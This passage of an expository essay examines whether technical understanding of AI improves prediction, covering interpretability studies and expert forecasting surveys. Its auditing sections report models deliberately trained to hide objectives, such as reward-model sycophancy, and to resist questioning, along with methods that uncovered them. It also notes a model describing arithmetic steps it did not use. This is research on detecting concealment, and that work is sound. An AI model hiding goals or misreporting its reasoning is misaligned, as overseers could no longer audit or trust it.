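| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before hearing about the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the odd mix of rooms | Yes without the warning, no with it |

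Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, since a short warning about the rooms removed the difference.

The researchers had used the same numbers to design the three-bathroom apartment. They noticed how much the formula added for a bathroom and asked where that would go wrong. So knowing how the model worked did let someone predict its worst errors. But the researchers were looking for errors and had plenty of time, while the participants were lay people earning at most $2.50 for pricing a series of apartments.

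### Explanations that people like

Most models are too complicated to display in full, so researchers have developed methods that explain one prediction at a time. A popular one, LIME, makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model's output for similar inputs.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested LIME and four other explanation methods on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether a film review was positive, and another judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students predicted the models' outputs, studied explanations, and predicted again. The models were wrong in half the test cases, so students could not predict the outputs well just by working out the right answers.

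LIME raised students' accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points. A method that points to a similar known example raised accuracy by almost 10 points when students had to predict how editing an input would change the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no other clear improvements. They made twenty overlapping comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance, so these two results are uncertain. The study had so few students that it could also have missed real benefits.

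The students rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students made better predictions with the explanations they rated highly. A combination of four methods got some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve predictions.

Professionals can also trust an explanation too readily. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied eleven people who worked on machine learning at a large technology company. The researchers gave them a model, its data and a standard tool that charts how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The exercise contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the chart showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age. Only four of the eleven questioned it. One who didn't said, "Not sure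 why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Nobody did the exercise without a tool, so we can't tell whether the charts made them miss problems or they would have missed them anyway.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were just as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable. They had less confidence in the model, but on average still thought it was ready to use. More experienced data scientists were less likely to make this mistake.

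In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a similar error, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices work, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. People had mistaken recognising the parts for knowing how the parts work together. They were most overconfident about devices with many visible parts, which may be why a chart of a model's features is so reassuring.

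Scientists may have the same illusion about their own subjects. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) says that most people overestimate their understanding and that, according to recent views, scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take this possibility seriously. An engineer's feeling of understanding a model is therefore weak evidence that they do understand it, and asking them for specific predictions is a better check.

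Explanations of language models raise the same problem, because the models write so well. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting an explanation more fluently did not necessarily make it more useful for predicting a model's answers. Pointing to the sentence that most influenced the answer helped more. But the predictor in this experiment was a language model, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that models used in place of people can bypass the explanations.

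### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Nobody can display the workings of a large language model on a screen the way Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues displayed their formula, but *Circuit Tracing* describes a partial substitute developed by Anthropic's researchers. They train a second set of components to imitate part of the network using features that people can interpret, then graph which features influence which others as the model responds to a particular prompt.

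In 2025 they used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what happens when it adds 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel:

1. One path makes a rough estimate of the sum, about 92.
2. The other looks only at the last digits. Since 6 plus 9 is 15, the answer must end in 5.
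3. Later features combine the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had probably learned this description from explanations people wrote, while it learned to do the sum by predicting the right answer. The answer was right, but a user who relied on Claude's description would have been wrong about how it did the sum.

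Knowing the real method could help someone predict Claude's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets an answer ten too low, whereas Claude's answer could be ten too low or ten too high if its rough estimate were far enough off. But anyone who only wants to know how often Claude adds two-digit numbers correctly can test it on a few hundred sums.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ends with "grab it", and Claude completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, the researchers had guessed that Claude wrote such lines word by word, without much planning, and picked a rhyming word only when it reached the end.

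The researchers found that Claude had planned how the second line would end. Features for "rabbit" were active before Claude wrote the line's first word, and the line led up to "rabbit". To check this, the researchers suppressed those features, and Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

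These changes are much stronger evidence than a chart of active features, because the researchers altered one part of the computation and the output changed accordingly. Looking inside the model also corrected a mistake by people who knew as much as anyone about how it was built. Because Claude was trained to produce text one word at a time, they had guessed that it also chose its rhymes one word at a time.

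### Searching for a hidden objective

Safety researchers hope that methods for looking inside a model will reveal what it hides in conversation. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by training a version of Claude to have a secret objective and asking other researchers to find it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the experiment.

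The secret objective was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a model's answers during training, even when this conflicted with what people wanted. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and taught them to Claude. They then trained it not to reveal its objective when questioned.

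Four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

This result can't show how much interpretability helped, though it is often taken as a success for the field. The successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, and the fourth team had neither. Researchers did find internal features that became active when the model was pursuing its objective. But the training data was probably a very large advantage, because it included documents describing the invented biases, and a team could learn much of the secret by reading them. If a model acquired a bad objective by accident, as happened with emergent misalignment, its training data might not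 describe that objective.

Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access.

One of the most striking techniques was to make Claude write the user's next message. Marks and colleagues had trained Claude to keep its objective secret when it spoke as the assistant, but not when it wrote the user's side of the conversation, and there it sometimes gave the objective away. This technique requires control over the exact text the model receives, but not looking at the model's internals or understanding its weights.

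A later replication, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), gives more support to internal methods. The team trained Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to have the same kind of objective. After they trained it to resist questioning, the trick of writing the user's message no longer worked. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features, and found a feature that was active when the model exploited the invented biases, for example by adding a country's population or recommending a film.

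However, the same feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers already knew what the model was hiding, and they were not sure that the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

### Internal methods against plain testing

Three studies from 2026 compare tools that look inside a model with evidence from its behaviour alone. All three use AI agents as the investigators, so researchers can repeat the test hundreds of times.

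In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each case had ten fields, such as the level of oversight or the colour of a car, and the rule depended on one to four of them. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others, with or without the output of a tool for looking inside the model.

Asking a model to explain its rule worked at least as well as any internal tool when the model had learned to explain it truthfully. When a model gave no explanation or a false one, the most useful tools were those that estimated how much a small change in each field would affect the decision, which raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the less useful tools mostly detected which fields and values were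 present, rather than which ones the decision depended on.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a less structured task in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool had a second language model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, so it relied entirely on the target model's behaviour.

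Internal tools had mixed effects. On the models easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained harder not to confess, they lowered it by nearly 4 points. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads.

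In one group of tests, a sparse autoencoder did help the investigator discover a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with the tool and 1 of 16 without it. Two of the behavioural tools did better, with 15 successes in 16 attempts each.

These models' odd behaviour came from special training, so the results may not apply to odd behaviour that arises without it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that arises without such training. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looked for unexpected responses.

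In one case, Google's Gemma model had to explain a computer function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, typically 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names "max" and "min" had caused the error.

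Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such investigations into a prediction test. An AI agent read a conversation and estimated how likely a particular change to the prompt was to change the model's behaviour. The researchers had already run the altered prompt, so they could check the estimate. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes the activity in ordinary language.

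None of the tools improved the predictions, even though the researchers tried two target models, three families of AI predictors and an overnight search for better ways to use the tools. The tools sometimes provided a helpful clue. On the Gemma question, one tool's output indicated that the model was probably representing a random integer between min and max. But on other questions, the tools missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. Their output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already read in the conversation, but almost never indicated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

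This is the most direct evidence against the idea that seeing inside a language model improves predictions of what it will do, but it has limits. The agents could read the model's activity but not alter it, so the test excluded the kind of experiment that made the rhyme result convincing. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple, and tools for looking inside a model might be more useful for detecting a complicated deception. Human interpretability researchers might use these tools better than AI agents do, though the study gives no particular reason to expect this.

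Practice with feedback worked much better. Training language models on the results of these experiments made them substantially better at predicting how other changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. The AI system that Wen and colleagues trained to choose between research ideas also improved by learning from thousands of earlier outcomes.

The negative result matters for the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, because those reports use similar tools. Karvonen and colleagues cite claims such as "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". Most case studies in these reports don't compare the tool's output with what someone could learn by reading the conversation, so it is generally unclear how much the tool added. The researchers still consider such tools valuable for detecting internal states, but recommend treating their output about causes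 as only suggestive evidence.

### How much of a model anyone can explain

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a large model they understand, but the limits of circuit tracing give a rough idea. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, including the sum and the rhyme, come from that quarter.

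According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, even a successful graph captures only a fraction of the model's computation on short, simple prompts, and a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. The components that the researchers use to imitate the network are imperfect, so each graph also includes some activity that they can't interpret. And the graphs show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the word it came from.

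A current AI agent may process hundreds of thousands of words in a single task. An expert who says she knows how such a model works may know its architecture and training in great detail, and may have traced how a smaller model adds two numbers, but nobody has traced the computation behind a day's work by an agent. If she predicts that the agent will fail at some task, she is almost certainly relying on something else, such as experience with similar models or an argument from how it was trained.

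## Surveys of AI researchers checked against events

Governments and companies ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do most human work, and researchers have been predicting dates for this since the 1960s.

### Simon, Minsky and the early forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had co-written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said that *Life* had misquoted him. Both forecasts appear on the website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). It also lists a 1958 prediction by Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but this took until 1997.

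Simon and Minsky understood their programs far better than anyone understands a language model, because people had written every rule and could read it. But the rules of a program that proves theorems in logic don't show how many more rules a program would need to run a farm, or whether anyone could write them.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years away. The experts' dates looked no different from the non-experts' dates, or from those in predictions that had already failed. Many of the dates had not yet arrived, so the study could show only that the two groups' predictions looked alike, though people sometimes summarise it as showing that experts are no more accurate than anyone else.

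For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts the same questions in 2012 and 2013. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and few of its members did technical work. That group's median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2048. The median was 2050 among the 29 people who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. The two groups must have differed a great deal in technical knowledge, but their median dates were almost the same.

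### Asking thousands of researchers

The longest series of such surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run since 2016. AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences, so nobody has to decide who counts as an expert. The first two surveys covered the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal.

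| Survey | People who answered | Response rate | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and released it in September 2026, with a summary titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Respondents forecast when AI would solve famous unsolved problems in mathematics. AI solved one almost three decades before their median date, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

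A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part, objecting that many were written from the viewpoint of people who fear that AI will end humanity. Few others seem to have done the same. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end.

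The surveys ask when each of several dozen tasks will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. AI Impacts asks half the respondents for the years in which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gives the other half three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asks for the probability at each. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, then turn the answers into a single forecast:

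1. They fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, which gives that person a probability for every future year.
2. They average everyone's probabilities for each year.
3. They report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

A typical respondent might not give that year. Suppose three people put the chance of some milestone by 2045 at 2%, 5% and 83%. The average is 30%, although two of the three consider the milestone very unlikely by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that real answers were lopsided in this way, so using the middle answer instead of the average changes the forecast considerably. He prefers the middle answer, but with very low confidence.

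Fitting the curves makes less difference, although it can misrepresent individual answers. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%.

### Five forecasts from 2016

The 2016 forecasts have had the longest time to come true. For these five, the outcome is fairly clear.

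| Task | Forecast year for an even chance | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee | 2022 | Not by 2022 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high marks | 2026 | 2023 |
| Do a lorry driver's job better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Not yet |

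In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, though not in the tournament itself. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on computer code, could write a sorting program. GPT-4 got the top mark in an American school exam in US history that includes essays. Self-driving lorries have carried freight on some Texas motorways since 2025, but motorway driving is only part of a lorry driver's job.

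These errors are modest, and a forecast of an even chance by 2026 is compatible with success in 2023. But AI managed the two writing tasks earlier than forecast, while at least one of the physical tasks took longer. Averaging the errors would hide this difference, because underestimates of language models would partly cancel overestimates of robots.

The essay forecast was also good for its time. The researchers made it a year before Google introduced the transformer, so they can't have based it on how today's models work. Those who answered in summer 2022 had read about the transformer and GPT-3, and they still expected the essay to take years, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out. The survey closed on 3 August. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that month, and ChatGPT came out in November. Researchers elsewhere also knew how to train a transformer, but a few people at OpenAI could have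 given a much better answer than the rest of the field because they had access to GPT-4.

In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the surveys after 2016 gave later dates than the 2016 survey for 15 of 18 tasks. The method may explain some of this shift, which is surprising given how quickly AI improved. AI Impacts kept tasks on the list after AI had completed them, and the gamma distribution used for the forecasts can only produce dates after the survey. A task that a model had completed in 2021 therefore still got a forecast of 2024 or later.

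### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. It asks some respondents when unaided machines will accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when this will be true of every occupation. It tells both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. In 2023 the answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

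In all three surveys, the predicted date for machines to do all occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for all tasks. This is hard to make sense of, because an occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon's tasks, for example, include examining patients, operating and talking to families. If machines can do every task, they can do the surgeon's, so the date for occupations should not be much later than the date for tasks.

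Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions got different answers. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and one asking people to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of difficulties that they didn't think of when asked about "every task".

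Respondents most often named "computer and mathematical" occupations, which include their own, as among the last to be automated (91 answers). They expected AI to need 12 years from 2023 to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper. They gave 19 years, or until 2042, for researching and writing one, which is two years longer than they gave for wiring a house. The 2042 date already looks late, since Opus 5.5 has matched the best human attempts at designing AI experiments in TasteVal, although a research paper requires more than that.

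Asking for a probability instead of a year also changes the forecast. Adamczewski gives the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| What AI Impacts asked in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance reaches 50% | 20 years | 70 years |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

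When asked about tasks, respondents who had to name a year put a 50% chance 20 years away, while those who had to give probabilities put it 40 years away. After curve-fitting and averaging, the two estimates are 17 and 34 years, or about 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which way of asking is more accurate, so they weight both equally, which gives the well-known date of 2047. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations, used the median instead of the mean, and got a 50% chance by 2073.

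The researchers could also have extrapolated the trend in their own area. AI Impacts asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it. If someone had seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years, the remaining three-quarters would take 15 years at the same speed. The median extrapolation was 19 years, close to the 24-year forecast for tasks and far below the 93-year forecast for occupations.

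Someone with a settled view of when AI will reach human level would give about the same date however the question was worded. These researchers seem to have worked out their answers when asked, and their knowledge of AI was consistent with dates decades apart.

### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

Comparing surveys that used the same wording is more informative. The forecast date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in a survey fourteen months later.

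Neither the additional conferences in the 2023 survey nor the mixture of question forms explains the change. People from the new and old conferences gave similar answers. Among people who had to name a year, the change was too large to be due to chance. Even the question form that produces later dates gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years that AI Impacts got from both forms together in 2022.

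ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the two surveys. They were impressive to use, but outside researchers learned little from them about how language models work. The general method was already public, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, architecture and training method. Between 2016 and 2022, by contrast, researchers learned about the transformer, large-scale pre-training and scaling laws, but the forecast moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060.

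Researchers therefore seem to have changed their minds because of what models could do rather than because of anything new about how the models worked. Lay people could see the same abilities by using a chatbot. The surveys can't prove this explanation, since open letters about AI risk and heavy publicity in 2023 may also have influenced researchers.

The researchers' forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the forecast date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later. The researchers may have had firmer views about particular tasks, or a date four decades away may be so uncertain that one impressive product can easily move it by a decade.

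### Did researchers who knew more answer differently?

None of these surveys tested how well researchers understood AI systems, but AI Impacts did record seniority and citation counts, which ought to correlate with understanding. In 2016, neither predicted when a researcher expected human-level AI.

In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Universities in Asia presumably don't teach a different account of how neural networks learn, so the difference probably comes from something else, such as general attitudes to technology.

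The choice of conferences allows a rough comparison between subfields. NeurIPS and ICML concentrate on machine learning, while two of the conferences added in 2023, AAAI and IJCAI, also cover other kinds of AI. If detailed knowledge of machine learning pointed to a particular date, researchers from the two pairs of conferences should have disagreed with each other more than they did. This is weak evidence, because many people who publish at AAAI also work on machine learning.

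Thinking about the question for longer might matter more than technical knowledge. AI Impacts asked researchers how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Those who had thought about it little gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as everyone else, but this does not show whether thinking about the subject improves forecasts of dates.

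As in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, many respondents may not work on language models. Researchers can qualify for an invitation with a paper on robot arms, medical images or the statistics of small samples. The typical respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years. Very senior people were under-represented, since authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited.

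The surveys are therefore a reasonable test of whether the general knowledge that most AI researchers share, including how networks are built and trained, helps them judge what AI can do. They are a much weaker test for the few hundred people who train the largest models, because those people know details that others don't and see the results first.

### Would more effort have helped?

Defenders of expert judgement can reply that researchers gave these answers in a hurry, since the whole survey takes about 15 minutes. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), everyone was offered $50 for taking part in that round, with no extra payment for accuracy. Respondents had no chance to discuss their reasons, look up earlier trends or revise answers that contradicted each other.

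Some answers do look hurried. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, data or researcher effort. Suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. A researcher who saw the questions about tasks and occupations side by side would probably notice that their dates were inconsistent and change at least one of them.

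AI researchers also have no special training in forecasting, and a short course like the one Tetlock and colleagues tested might help. Averaging their forecasts can help too, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share, such as expecting writing an essay to be much harder for a machine than it was.

If this defence is right, the surveys are poor evidence of how well experts could forecast with more time. They would still be good evidence of how reliable the figures quoted by newspapers and governments are, such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047", because those figures come from the same hurried answers.

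Experts who forecast more regularly have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the views of a standing panel in spring 2026. The institute asked how long a software task the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time people need for it. The median expert expected 3.4 hours. Todd notes that AI had already reached three hours in April, with eight months of the year left.

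## AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public in the same contests

Forecasting contests demand more of people than AI Impacts' quick surveys do. Contest questions have definite dates, participants can earn prizes for accuracy, and the organisers keep every answer to score later.

In several contests, superforecasters have also answered the same AI questions as AI researchers. They earned that title with accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics, and few of them know in detail how a language model works. Few of the researchers have practised forecasting. If predicting AI depends on knowing how models work, the researchers' forecasts should be more accurate.

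### Steinhardt's contest

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict future scores on two tests for language models. One, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the other, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the MATH problems by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. At the end of that month, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50.3%.

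AI experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters had, but they seem to have learned from this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the contest's second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts were good. The best MATH score in the second year was 69.6%, and he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. For MMLU, he had given a 66% chance to a score lower than the actual best.

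In 2021, Steinhardt already knew how neural networks learn, so that knowledge alone can't explain the improvement. He probably learned more from being badly wrong. Knowing the field may still have helped him see that Minerva's score was part of a trend rather than a fluke, but two good forecasts by one professor are very little evidence.

### A tournament with teams and prizes

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or long-run risk in general. They forecast the chance of human extinction and of many nearer events that could be scored within a few years.

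Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the whole process.

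The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward good long-range forecasts, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say, according to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. They also gave prizes for well-argued reasons. The questions about the next few years matter more here because their answers don't depend on anyone's opinion.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. QuALITY, the third test in the table, consists of questions about long passages of text.

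| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Odds in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 to 1 |

The olympiad forecasts are the easiest of these to score. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts' Brier score is therefore (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50%.

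The two Brier scores look similar, but the experts gave the actual result almost four times the probability, so it favours their forecast by 3.7 to 1. The four results are closely related, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected and this raised all of them at once. The table is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Only if the results were unrelated could we multiply the odds in the last column, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

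### Experts expected too much of climate technology

The institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was very small, at 0.18 standard deviations. The experts' advantage on AI therefore didn't extend to the whole set of questions.

Two questions about climate technology suggest a reason.

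| Quantity in 2024 | Result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in millions of tonnes | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

On both questions the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Perhaps experts in any technology tend to expect a lot of progress in it, as AI Impacts suspected of AI researchers. That tendency would have made experts' forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture. If so, the AI experts came closer partly by luck, because their field happened to progress quickly.

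This may not explain everything, because the climate experts and the AI experts were different people, and there were only a few of each. But anyone who attributes the AI experts' higher forecasts to their technical knowledge would also need to explain why the climate experts' knowledge didn't protect them.

### How technical were the experts?

The organisers classed 32 of the 80 experts as AI specialists, based on their publications and work history. The label could cover someone who studies AI policy or risk but has never trained a model, so the number with technical training may have been well below 32.

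Two participants who disagreed about AI risk both complained afterwards about other participants' lack of expertise in AI. One, a superforecaster, hadn't noticed anybody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The other thought most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of it. These are just impressions, and most participants knew their teammates only by anonymous usernames.

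The experts also differed from the superforecasters in other ways. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members follow AI closely, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Someone who reads about each new model as it comes out could easily expect more progress than a geopolitical forecaster does, even if they know no more about how the models work.

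Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others, so the superforecasters may have learned little of what the experts knew. One participant spent 90 minutes on his first forecast, then waited so long for feedback that he forgot his reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads were a good place to settle such complicated disagreements.

### The public, and two simple rules

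An educated sample of the public did far worse than the experts or the superforecasters. Its score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, which would put it at about the third percentile of the tournament. The superforecasters matched the experts without being specialists, so practice with probabilities and many hours of work are more likely explanations for the gap than knowledge of the subjects.

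The institute also tried two rules that require no knowledge. One predicts no change, and the other extends the current trend. On average, individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

This result, which looks bad for experts, combines all 38 questions. Many of them asked about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and a rule that predicts no change does well on both. AI has changed much faster. The no-change rule gives zero probability to a first gold medal at the olympiad, so its Brier score on that question is 1, worse than either group's. Extending the trend might have worked very well for MATH, where the best score had just risen from about 7% to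 50% in a year, but it offered little help with the olympiad, because no AI system had yet won any medal.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions from an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, so their forecasts had no overall bias. They also did much worse than forecasters usually do on the site, despite the prize money. Prieto doubts that some of the measures other than test scores are very informative about AI. One was the total computing power of the world's leading supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

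### A panel that answers every month

The institute's next project allows a better comparison because it includes more people with technical knowledge and asks them about AI repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which began in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency.

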